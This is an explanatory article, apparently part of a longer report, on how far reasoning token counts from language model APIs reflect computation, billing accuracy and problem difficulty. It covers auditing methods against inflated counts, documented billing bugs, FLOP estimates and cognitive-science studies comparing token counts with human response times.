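With four tokens, the provider would hash the fingerprints to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and the root would be H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)). To check the third token, the auditor needs its fingerprint and two extra hashes, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The number of extra hashes grows slowly with the length of the trace, so checking one token in a trace of 1,024 takes only ten. If the provider changed the token after sending the root, the root the auditor calculates would not match the one the provider sent.

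This prevents the provider from just writing a larger number in the usage record, because every claimed token needs an entry in the structure. But the provider could fill the extra entries with junk, such as random words, repeated passages or reasoning from another user's problem. The second part of CoIn therefore checks the content. Two small neural networks compare the embeddings and estimate whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the final answer. The audit starts with 30% of the blocks and continues with more if they fail. CoIn flags the provider only if no check has passed when there are no blocks left to test.

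Sun, Wang and colleagues tested CoIn on DeepSeek-R1 traces that they had padded themselves, and it detected up to 94.7% of them. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, the detection rate fell to 40.1%, so a provider that inflated its counts modestly would usually pass a single audit. Five independent audits would catch it at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.599⁵), but repeated audits also make an honest provider more likely to fail at least one. CoIn also requires the provider to compute the embeddings and hashes, so a researcher can't apply it to an ordinary response from Claude or GPT-6.

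Wang and colleagues, who include some of CoIn's developers, object that hashes offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process and can choose what to reveal. Their own system, PALACE, estimates the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the visible answer. They trained small language models on problems with known reasoning lengths, using reinforcement learning with the reward

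R = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y),

where y is the true number of reasoning tokens and ŷ is the prediction. If the true length is 2,000, a prediction of 1,500 earns 0.75 and a prediction of 4,000 or more earns nothing. Another small model first sorts each prompt by subject, such as maths or medicine, and selects the version of the predictor trained for it. PALACE flags a response if the reported count is too far from the prediction.

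In one test that Wang and colleagues highlight, 63.81% of the predictions came within 33% of the true count, while no competing method reached 50%. That is too imprecise to check a single response. Much better predictions may not be possible, because the same prompt leads to very different lengths on different runs. As described earlier, GPT-5 Mini's reasoning counts on repeated AIME problems had a standard deviation of 38% of the mean. If those counts followed a normal distribution, someone who predicted the exact mean for every problem would be within 33% of the actual count only about 65% of the time.

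Effort settings make prediction harder still. PALACE's predictor takes the problem, the answer and their lengths as input, but not the effort level. The same correct answer might follow 500 tokens of reasoning at low effort and 5,000 at high, so a predictor trained on one level could flag accurate counts from another. Checking totals over many requests is more promising, because random errors partly cancel out and a provider that doubled every count would stand out. But PALACE has to be trained on genuine reasoning traces that the provider releases, so the objection to CoIn still partly applies.

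Statistical auditing might catch a provider that overstates its token counts. The same text can have several possible token counts, so a dishonest provider could always report a higher one than the model produced. Suppose honest counts for a set of answers average 100 tokens and typically vary by 10 from one answer to the next. A reported count of 103 for one answer would be unremarkable. Over 400 answers, though, an honest average should nearly always stay between 99 and 101, so an average of 103 would be strong evidence of a problem. The auditor has to see the text, so in Anthropic's specimen record the audit would cover the 36 tokens of the answer and none of the 312 tokens of reasoning.

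All three methods rely on evidence from the provider they are meant to check: embeddings and hashes for CoIn, sample reasoning traces for PALACE, and reported token counts for statistical auditing.

### Known errors in usage records

Providers have issued wrong usage records and bills, but the known cases look like software faults, and none shows a provider deliberately inflating a reasoning token count. The dishonest providers in the research on CoIn and PALACE are simulated.

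The best-documented case concerns GPT-5.6 in July 2026. In *Gpt-5.6*, a forum user called Ben_B describes requests from ChessBench, a project that has language models play chess against each other, that each asked for a single move. In the worst case, the answer was "d1d4" and the record listed 466,818 output tokens, although it listed only 21,064 reasoning tokens, a plausible number for a hard position.

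GPT-5.6 divides its hidden reasoning into items of roughly 512 tokens. Ben_B and another user, dogleg, worked out that the software seemed to add the running total of reasoning tokens to the output again after every item. With R reasoning tokens in k items of equal size, and v visible tokens, the reported output would be

v + R + R × (k + 1) / 2.

Only v + R is correct. In one of dogleg's tests, the model wrote 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven items and gave a four-character answer. If the answer counts as four tokens, the formula gives 4 + 3,624 + 14,496 = 18,124, the total in the record.

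Longer reasoning has more items and larger running totals, so the error grows roughly with the square of the length. *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens* reports a $250 charge for one maths query. The record showed that reasoning stopped at the cap of 128,000 tokens, but it listed 16 million output tokens. The formula also explains this total, because 128,000 tokens make 250 items of 512 tokens each, and their running totals add up to about 16.1 million.

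The reasoning field appears to have been right. In another test, dogleg set a cap of 16,384 tokens. The model stopped at the cap, and the record showed exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens but 273,250 output tokens. If the model had written 273,250 tokens, the cap would have stopped it much earlier. Ben_B also timed the responses. The output total for the worst call implied a speed of about 2,000 tokens per second, while the reasoning counts implied speeds between 60 and 92 tokens per second on all 715 GPT-5.6 calls. The reasoning counts also correlated with the response times at 0.92.

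Ben_B's bill matched the inflated totals, and Ben_B estimated that about $284 of a $320 charge was excess. OpenAI's support staff asked for details and passed the case to a specialist team. Ben_B also found output totals about twice the correct size for o1, o3-mini and GPT-5.4 nano. On 29 May, o3's records went from correct to inflated in under four minutes, although Ben_B's program hadn't changed.

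OpenAI has acknowledged other accounting mistakes. One GPT-5.6 user had a prompt of 4,583 tokens, but the record listed 3,945 tokens as read from the cache and 4,580 as written to it. A reply on OpenAI's behalf in *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing* called this a bug, said the company had fixed it and promised to calculate refunds. OpenAI also refunded Nao Shimizu, who reports in *Batch API charged $212 for gpt-5.4-pro with zero completed results* that 34 requests led to 98 internal runs and no results. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI undercounted most subscribers' use of its new models during launch week and didn't charge them for the difference. That error affected subscription allowances, not the reasoning counts in the API.

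A fault like the one in GPT-5.6 can distort research results far more than rounding or tokenizer differences. In Ben_B's worst case, a researcher who calculated reasoning as a share of output would get 4.5% instead of nearly 100%, and one who subtracted the answer from the output would get about 22 times the reported reasoning count. The conversion formula would also fail, estimating the hidden trace at less than one token, because it takes v from the same faulty total.

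These errors are easy to catch by comparing the fields. On a request without tools, the reasoning tokens plus the visible answer's tokens should come close to the output total, and the total should never exceed the cap. Setting a low cap that the run is sure to hit gives a known value to test the reasoning field against. Response times can reveal a sudden change in how a provider counts, though they also depend on the provider's hardware and load. None of these checks would expose a provider that raised the reasoning count and the output total together by 10%.

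## What a token count says about computation

An accurate reasoning token count gives the number of passes a model made while reasoning. To calculate the total computation, a researcher also needs to know how much arithmetic each pass took. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition.

### The cost of one token

Most of a language model's parameters are weights, which are numbers in large tables. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight model for writing code, explains that during a pass the model multiplies each weight by an input value and adds the result to a running total. At two operations per weight, a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs to generate a token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the same estimate to study how models improve with size.

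N counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups at a time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, so a token requires about 10 billion FLOPs instead of 234 billion.

Some of the arithmetic also depends on the length of the text. In an operation called attention, the model compares the current token with every earlier one and takes in information from the relevant ones. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the cost of a token with L tokens of context as

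f(L) = 2N + 4 · n_layers · n_heads · d_head · L.

n_layers is the number of layers (the successive stages of a pass), n_heads is the number of attention units in each layer, and d_head is how many numbers each unit uses to represent a token. The factor of 4 comes from the two FLOPs per number needed to score an earlier token's relevance and the two more needed to mix in its content.

*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) provides the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The parameter work takes about 14 billion FLOPs per token, and attention adds 524,288 FLOPs for each earlier token. Adding these up over a whole text, and ignoring the prompt, gives the following totals in TFLOP (trillions of FLOPs):

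| Tokens written | Parameter work | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 0.3 | 14.2 |
| 10,000 | 139.6 | 26.2 | 165.8 |
| 50,000 | 697.9 | 655.4 | 1,353.3 |

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* says that a given model's computation is "directly proportional" to its reasoning tokens, and defines computation as the expected token count. This is nearly right for short traces but understates the difference in computation for long ones. In the table, 10 times as many tokens take 11.7 times the arithmetic, and 50 times as many take 95 times the arithmetic. Token counts still correctly show which of two runs of the same model on the same prompt used more computation.

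Kaplan and colleagues left attention out of their estimate because they worked with texts of about 1,000 tokens, where it hardly mattered. Reasoning traces can be far longer. The model's design determines how quickly the computation for attention grows with length, and providers of closed models seldom publish enough detail about the design to calculate this.

To run a model, hardware must read the parameters from memory as well as do arithmetic. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates the time per token as the time taken by the slower of the two. When the hardware handles only a few requests at once, reading takes longer than arithmetic, so response time can be a poor guide to FLOPs.

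*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the parameter work once a model has written more than 4,096 tokens. This seems to contradict the table above because the paper's figure also counts memory access, converted into equivalent FLOPs. By that measure, small models with long traces use more compute than the 2N estimate. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 GB, but needs another 3.5 GB to store its intermediate results for 32,000 tokens.

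### Comparing two models

A token count can put two different models in the wrong order. Suppose one model uses 5 billion parameters per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while another uses 100 billion and writes 200. Leaving out attention, the arithmetic is

- 2 × (5 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1 × 10¹³ FLOPs for the first model
- 2 × (100 × 10⁹) × 200 = 4 × 10¹³ FLOPs for the second

The second model wrote a fifth as many tokens and did four times as much arithmetic.

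By the same calculation, the imagined puzzle study with 6,000 tokens per puzzle involved more arithmetic than the one with 2,000 only if its model used more than a third as many parameters per token as the other study's model. Threefold differences in parameters per token are common between models.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much arithmetic several open-weight models used to check conversations between users and AI assistants for harmful content. The last column below applies the 2N estimate to the tokens each model wrote. Nearly all the remaining arithmetic comes from reading the conversation and from attention.

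| Model and effort | Parameters per token | Mean tokens written | Total TFLOP | TFLOP for writing, by 2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, high | 3.6 billion | 1,758 | 29.9 | 12.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, low | 3.6 billion | 146 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, max | 18 billion | 930 | 98.4 | 33.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, low | 18 billion | 20 | 64.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, xhigh | 25.6 billion | 766 | 140.3 | 39.2 |
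| Iris Content Guard | 3.2 billion | 0 | 9.8 | 0 |

GLM-5.3-Flash at low effort wrote about 1% as many tokens as GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B at high effort, but did more than twice as much arithmetic. Even within one model, the count exaggerated the effect of the effort setting on total computation. GLM-5.3-Flash wrote 46 times as many tokens at max effort as at low, and its total arithmetic rose by only about half. (The two GPT-OSS-Safeguard runs used different versions of the serving software, so the gap between them may not be due to effort alone.)

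Nobody outside the companies can make such a table for Claude or GPT-6, because providers rarely publish N. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* lists the sizes of ten open-weight models but gives no size for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Prices are a weak substitute, since they also reflect hardware costs, competition and profit. A researcher who compares the token counts of two closed models therefore cannot determine which one did more arithmetic.

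### Reading, and work pooled into one count

Reasoning token counts leave out the arithmetic a model does to process its input. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate of two FLOPs per parameter to every token a model processes, so an input token takes about as much arithmetic as an output token. Some models are exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token.

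Processing input can account for most of an agent's computation, though it adds little for a short logic puzzle. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five software repairs, using twelve versions of each task description and three effort levels. Output, including reasoning, made up 2.7% of the tokens processed.

That figure understates the importance of output, because 96.3% of the input came from a cache and the server didn't repeat the parameter work for it. Of every 100 tokens, 2.7 were output and about 3.6 were new input, so output made up roughly 43% of the tokens that needed parameter work. The cached text still added to the computation, because attention compares each new token with all of it.

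Output tokens accounted for 51.1% of the bill in Smékal's experiment. Providers generally charge more for output than for input (five times as much for Claude Fable 5), although the arithmetic per token is similar for both. A bill therefore tends to overstate output's share of the arithmetic, while a raw count of all tokens processed understates it.

Caching also means that two requests with the same reasoning token count can require very different amounts of computation. As described earlier, changing Claude's effort level resets the cache. In a long conversation, this could add a lot of arithmetic that the reasoning count doesn't include.

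OpenAI's pro mode also makes the count harder to interpret, because it combines all the work on a request into one total. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models doesn't describe how that work is organised. A pro response that lists 12,000 reasoning tokens could have used them in one continuous trace or in four separate attempts of 3,000 tokens each.

With Llama-3.1-8B's figures, the single trace would take about 16% more arithmetic than the four attempts, because its later tokens have more text to attend to. A bigger difference is how many earlier results a pass can draw on. The last pass in the single trace can use the results of 11,999 earlier ones, while any pass in the four attempts can use at most 2,999, unless the system shares results between attempts. Pro and standard token counts therefore shouldn't go into the same average, even for one model at one effort level.

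### Arithmetic is not the same as useful reasoning

A model can do a lot of computation without producing any reasoning tokens. It computes as it reads the prompt and writes the answer, and it can solve part of the problem while doing so. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on the 2026 AIME in the experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier. It may have worked through the problems in its visible answers, which the reasoning token count excludes.

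Iris Content Guard, which Ovalle and colleagues built at the company Reflection, is a clearer case because it writes no text. It reads a conversation once and returns a score for each of 14 kinds of harm. With every model set to flag at most 5% of safe items, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. The best results from the other models were 66.1% and 65.7%.

This test put the reasoning models at a disadvantage because their scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. With each model's normal threshold, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost matched Iris on requests. Iris also had the advantage of training on more than 160,000 examples for this one task. The test shows that a model can do a task well without writing any reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasoning models could solve a new logic puzzle without writing theirs.

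A model can also do more arithmetic on a problem than the problem needs. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* reports that DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 reasoning tokens on a question about squaring and 817 on a longer question that combined it with a summation. The model was also less accurate on the shorter question (38% against 50%).

The same paper reports a test of whether this was typical. Eleven models solved 250 pairs of maths problems from different subjects, first each problem separately and then both together. If models wrote only what the problems required, the token count for the pair should be close to the sum of the separate counts. The average gap was between 32% and 53% of the average sum, depending on the model. Each model answered every question eight times, so chance variation probably explains only part of the gap.

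*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) goes further and objects to treating trace length as "thinking effort" at all. It finds only a tenuous link between length and the computation needed to solve a problem from scratch. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since token counts in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* rose very consistently when the same kind of problem needed more steps. But the objection is a good reason not to treat a difference of a few hundred tokens between two unrelated problems as a difference in the work they required.

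### Measuring effort inside the model

The 2N estimate assigns the same amount of parameter computation to every token, whether it is "and" or the result of a difficult calculation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers are enough to predict easy tokens such as "and", while later layers do more for content words, facts and reasoning.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, turned this into a measure of effort per token. For each token in a response, the method works as follows:

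1. It takes the model's internal state after each layer and converts it into a probability for every possible next token. The model normally does this conversion only after the last layer.
2. It measures how far each layer's probabilities are from the final ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical.
3. It finds the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. This is where the prediction "settles".
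4. If the prediction settles only in about the last 15% of the layers, the method labels the token a "deep-thinking token".

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens in a response whose predictions settle only in the model's late layers. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. In one example, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while the text after a plus or equals sign settled late. The answer, "13", settled late when the model first wrote it and earlier when the model repeated it.

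Chen and colleagues compared the deep-thinking ratio with token counts on four maths and science benchmarks, using eight combinations of model and effort level. They sorted the responses into five groups by each measure and calculated its correlation with the groups' accuracy. The average correlation was 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio and −0.594 for the token count, so longer responses tended to be wrong more often.

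Averaging over five groups removes most of the noise in these correlations, so the ratio would predict the correctness of a single response much less well. If the groups mixed easy and hard questions, part of the negative correlation for length would come from the hard questions, which get both longer traces and more wrong answers. A simpler measure of the model's confidence did nearly as well as the ratio, at 0.605.

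The effort setting changed the relationship between response length and accuracy. For gpt-oss-120b at low effort, longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. At high effort, longer responses were less accurate on all four, with correlations from −0.755 to −0.970. A researcher who treats length as a sign of useful reasoning could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on the effort setting.

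The deep-thinking ratio estimates how long the model's prediction kept changing as it passed through the layers. It doesn't measure arithmetic, because every token still goes through all the layers. Calculating the ratio requires the internal state after each layer and the table that converts states into token probabilities. Researchers can get both from an open-weight model, but closed providers return neither, and the ratio can't be calculated from a usage record.

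### What researchers can infer without the trace

For closed models, researchers can still find out why one model uses more tokens per correct answer than another. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, do this with three facts about each response: whether it was correct, whether it hit the output limit, and how many tokens the model generated, including the answer. They define efficiency as the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens:

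E₀ = 1,000 × r_ctx × r_logic / T̄

Here r_ctx is the share of responses that finished within the limit, r_logic is the share of finished responses that were correct, and T̄ is the mean number of tokens. A low score can therefore come from truncation, faulty logic or high token use.

Suppose two models attempt the same puzzles with these results:

| | Model A | Model B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
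| Finished within the limit | 90% | 60% | 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.50 |
| Correct when finished | 80% | 95% | 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84 |
| Mean tokens | 6,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 / 6,000 = 1.58 |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.50 × 0.84 × 1.58 ≈ 2 |

Model A is twice as efficient as Model B, although it makes more mistakes in the answers it finishes. Model B does worse because it writes more and often reaches the output cap, so raising the cap might help it more than better reasoning would.

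Kaiser and colleagues found similar differences among real models on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver tracks how several people's circumstances change. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate (76% and 75%), but o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens and Gemini averaged 14,416. Gemini was usually right when it finished, but it often hit the limit of 32,768 tokens for input and output together. Many of the less efficient models instead finished but got the answer wrong.

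The share of correct answers among finished responses can overstate the ability of a model that often reaches the token cap. The puzzles it finishes are probably the easier ones, so Model B's 95% might fall if a higher cap let it finish the rest. The proportion of failures attributed to truncation rather than faulty logic also depends on the cap, so two studies with different caps could give different diagnoses of the same model.

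A long response may just mean that the puzzle required a lot of work. To account for this, Kaiser and colleagues estimated the work in each CogniLoad puzzle by counting the conditions a solver has to check and the changes to the person in the question, then divided the number of tokens by this amount. The models averaged between 13.7 and 127.0 tokens per unit of work, a ninefold range. This is a reasonable measure of verbosity because every model faced the same puzzles, but it doesn't show whether the extra tokens were useful.

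For 12 models with visible reasoning traces, Kaiser and colleagues compressed the text with zlib, a standard program that shortens repeated passages. Depending on the model, the traces shrank to between 5% and 26% of their original size. A very low figure suggests that the model repeated itself a lot, though compression doesn't show whether the remaining text was correct or relevant.

When a model's reasoning trace is hidden, readers cannot tell from the token count how the model used its tokens. Suppose a closed model solves a puzzle with 3,000 reasoning tokens. It might have found the answer after 1,000 tokens and used the rest to check it, abandoned two attempts before a third one worked, or restated the same deduction dozens of times. The answer, the token count and the estimated number of arithmetic operations would be the same in every case.

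## Experiments that use token counts to measure difficulty

Psychologists often treat the time a person takes to answer a question as a sign of how hard it is. Several experiments use reasoning token counts in the same way. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same problems and checked whether the ones that took people longer also drew longer reasoning traces from the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1.

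The problems came from seven tasks, of which arithmetic was the easiest and a set of ARC puzzles was the hardest. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out the rule that links each pair of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

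Reasoning traces tended to be longer when people took longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, a later study that reuses most of the tasks, reports the earlier study's main results as a mean correlation of 0.57 within tasks and a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

The within-task correlation of 0.57 compares problems of the same type, such as one syllogism with another. Its square is about 0.32, so trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in human time among similar problems. The across-task correlation of 0.97 compares whole tasks, using one average per task for people and one for the model. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual problems, and the tasks range from simple sums to ARC puzzles, so a correlation close to 1 is much easier to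 reach. It is also uncertain because it rests on only seven points, with a standard 95% interval from about 0.80 to nearly 1.

Token counts could correlate highly with difficulty across tasks but not at all within them, for example if a model wrote exactly 200 tokens on every sum and 8,000 on every ARC puzzle. The within-task correlation, which is good but far from perfect, is therefore the relevant one for a researcher who wants to know which of two logic puzzles is harder.

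### Three objections and the replies

PNAS, the journal that published the study, printed three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. The earliest, by Dujmović, compared a bird with a car. As *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* summarises the argument, two systems can behave alike without working alike, so a correlation can't show that people and models share a method. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation was still worth explaining. They placed the similarity at the "rational" level, which concerns how a sensible solver would spread effort over problems rather than the steps it would take. This dispute matters more to psychology than to measuring difficulty, since a token count could rank puzzles correctly even if the model solved them very differently from people.

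In their letter *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that if extra tokens reflect useful work, adding or removing them should change how well the model does. They ran gpt-oss-120b on six of the original tasks at different effort levels and with no reasoning trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six.

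Vankov and colleagues also compared sums with one-digit and two-digit numbers, using 12 problems from the original study. People took longer on the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about as many tokens for both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn from training data in which harder problems come with longer solutions, and may reproduce that pattern without allocating extra computation to the difficulty itself.

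Some of these tasks are too easy for current models, which weakens the accuracy result as evidence. Reasoning can't raise a score much when it is already close to 100%. A later reanalysis of the same data left out arithmetic because every reasoning model got nearly everything right.

Token counts can measure difficulty even if the extra tokens don't cause the right answer. If a model had only learned to write more on problems that look hard, its token counts would still rank familiar problems well by difficulty. They would be less reliable for unfamiliar problems, or for easy problems that look hard. This should worry researchers who design new puzzles, since they often make superficial changes to see whether a model is misled.

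In their reply, de Varda and colleagues argued that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length reflects important aspects of a problem's complexity. For arithmetic, they looked at features such as the number of digits and whether the solver has to carry.

The last letter, by Hu, suggested that traces may be "performative scaffolding", meaning text that helps the model produce its next words without faithfully describing its computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to match the effort of human thinking. People's accounts of how they solved a problem aren't fully reliable either, but psychologists still find their response times useful.

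Padding can make token counts a misleading measure of difficulty. A researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) says that reasoning does improve models' answers, but that much of the text isn't useful and can be removed. That text still adds to the count. Padding every trace by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking of problems, but if a model pads some kinds of problem more than others, those problems will look harder than they are.

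### Does the match depend on the effort setting?

In all these arguments, the match between tokens and human time is either present or absent. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* tests whether the match changes with the effort setting. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles, which depend heavily on visual skills.

| Task | Problems | People who solved them |
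|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits, and arithmetic in words | 84 of each | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgments about causes | 144 | 58 |

For each model, task and effort level, they calculated

r = Corr(log C, log RT),

where C is the number of reasoning tokens on a problem and RT is the time people took. They considered three possibilities. The match might improve with effort, it might peak at medium because models think too little at low effort and too much at high, or it might stay the same.

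It stayed almost exactly the same. Every correlation within a task was positive, from 0.24 to 0.91, and the averages barely differed between levels:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average match within tasks, on the transformed scale used for testing | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.562 |
| Correlation across tasks | 0.893 | 0.887 | 0.892 |

The researchers then calculated a Bayes factor for each pair of levels, here the probability of the data if effort affects the match divided by their probability if it doesn't. The three results were 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference. By convention, a Bayes factor has to fall below 1/3 to count as even moderate evidence of no difference, so the tests were inconclusive. Each comparison had only 12 pairs of correlations (two models times six tasks). The researchers rely more on the near-identical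 averages.

The larger problem is that the effort setting barely changed the traces. On arithmetic, the mean token count was about the same at high effort as at low effort (a ratio of about 1.0). The differences were larger on the relational problems and the consistency judgments, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. According to the paper, a stable match would be uninformative if effort did not change the length of the traces, since three sets of nearly identical traces will produce nearly the same correlation. By that standard, the two arithmetic tasks, a third of the total, provide almost no evidence.

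Even a large change in length could leave the correlation unchanged. If high effort multiplied every count C by a constant k, then log(kC) = log k + log C, and adding a constant to every value doesn't affect a correlation. Suppose three puzzles take 100, 200 and 300 tokens at low effort and 300, 600 and 900 at high. Both sets correlate equally well with human times, but a count of 300 belongs to the hardest puzzle at low effort and the easiest at high. A stable correlation would therefore justify ranking puzzles by their token counts at any one effort level, but not mixing counts from different levels.

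### Is effort a ceiling?

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* proposes that these results occur because the effort level only limits how much the model may write, and training has already fixed how the model divides its tokens among problems. On this view, the short arithmetic traces didn't change because they were below the limit at every effort level.

This fits the arithmetic results but not other researchers' findings with the same models. A limit that doesn't affect short traces on one task shouldn't affect them on others. In *BiasTrace*, however, gpt-oss-120b's traces were already short at medium effort, and at low effort at least half were empty. Carlon and colleagues could also often identify the effort level from the first 64 tokens of a trace, which would be difficult if the setting only took effect near the end. The effort setting probably changes when the model starts and stops reasoning,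 by an amount that depends on the task. For these sums, that amount may be close to zero.

The empty traces in *BiasTrace* also make this correlation harder to calculate at low effort. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a researcher must either drop the empty traces or add a small number to every count. Dropping them would remove the questions that the model found easiest.

The paper's most useful evidence on difficulty comes from a closer analysis of arithmetic, which compared easier and harder versions of the problems. The comparisons covered four factors: the operation (addition or subtraction), the need to carry, the number of operands and the number of digits. With two models and two formats, this gave 16 comparisons per effort level. The models used more tokens on the harder version in all 16 comparisons at low and medium effort, and in 15 at high effort.

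The total of 47 out of 48 overstates the evidence, since the arithmetic traces were nearly the same length at all three effort levels. Sums with more digits or more operands are also longer to write down, so a model that just restated the question would use more tokens on them. Carrying is a cleaner test because it makes a sum harder without making it much longer. People took reliably longer on sums with carrying when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. Gpt-oss-120b also used reliably more tokens on sums with carrying when they were in digits, at all three effort levels. The smaller gpt-oss model did not match people as closely. This is decent evidence that the larger model's token counts reflect more than the length of the question, and it weakens the conclusion that Vankov and colleagues drew from 12 sums.

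How a developer trained the model may matter more than the effort level. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* cites earlier work on small models distilled from larger reasoning models. The small models still wrote long traces, but their token counts had a mean correlation of only 0.34 with human times, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. A distilled model's token counts are therefore a worse guide to difficulty, even if its traces look similar.

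### Longer traces on wrong answers

A token count reflects both how hard a problem is and how long the solver persists. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) separated the two by comparing right and wrong answers. Wang reanalysed data released by de Varda and colleagues for six open-weight reasoning models and three tasks. The main task was the ARC puzzles, with 400 items and 4,091 human attempts.

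The table gives the difference in length between wrong and right answers, in standard deviations of the logarithm of tokens or seconds. A positive number means that wrong answers took longer.

| Task | Reasoning models | People |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 1.47 to 3.13 (the four models with enough data) | −0.10 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 0.59 to 1.42 | 0.07 |
| Relational reasoning | 0.82 to 1.96 | −0.31 |

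On the ARC puzzles, the models' failed traces were typically about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones. Part of this gap arises because hard puzzles get both longer traces and more wrong answers, so Wang also compared attempts at the same puzzle. In that comparison, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones.

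The people who failed had often stopped early, though some worked hard first. The fastest quarter of their failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. The models tended to keep writing. Compared with successful traces of the same length, their failed ARC traces contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "actually", and their failed relational traces contained more repeated phrases.

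Wang explains the difference with a rule for when to stop thinking. Let V(sₜ) be the expected value of giving the best answer available after t units of thought, and κ the cost of one more unit. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ > 0.

People weigh the chance of progress against their time and effort. A model could continue for longer because it overestimates the chance of progress, because producing extra text takes it little effort, or because its training rewarded length itself. Researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right. To help distinguish them, Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs of the same problem and checking whether accuracy still rises with larger budgets.

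The relational problems are a partial exception. When Wang analysed only the models and compared attempts at the same problem, successful traces were longer than failed ones. Including people in the analysis reversed this result. Each model made only five to eight errors on the task, so neither result is reliable. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so even the ARC result compares different models on the same puzzle rather than successful and failed runs by the same model.

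Closed models show signs of the same pattern. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed several models on multiple-choice questions about oral surgery. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on questions it got right and 2.5 seconds on those it got wrong. GPT-4o, which doesn't write hidden reasoning, took 0.2 seconds either way. These are response times rather than token counts, but the two usually rise together.

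The asymmetry can make one experimental condition seem to require more reasoning per solution than another when it doesn't. Suppose that in both conditions a model averages 2,000 tokens on puzzles it solves and 4,000 on puzzles it fails. If it solves 90% of the puzzles in the first condition and 60% in the second, its mean is 2,200 tokens in the first and 2,800 in the second. The second condition seems to need 27% more reasoning, although successful traces average the same length in both. The second condition is harder in the sense that the model fails more often, and those additional failures account for all the extra tokens.

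When a model gets most problems wrong, its average token count mainly reflects its failed attempts. In Wang's data, DeepSeek-R1 got 237 of its 298 scored ARC puzzles wrong, and gpt-oss-120b got 322 of 389 wrong.

### Where counts stop tracking difficulty

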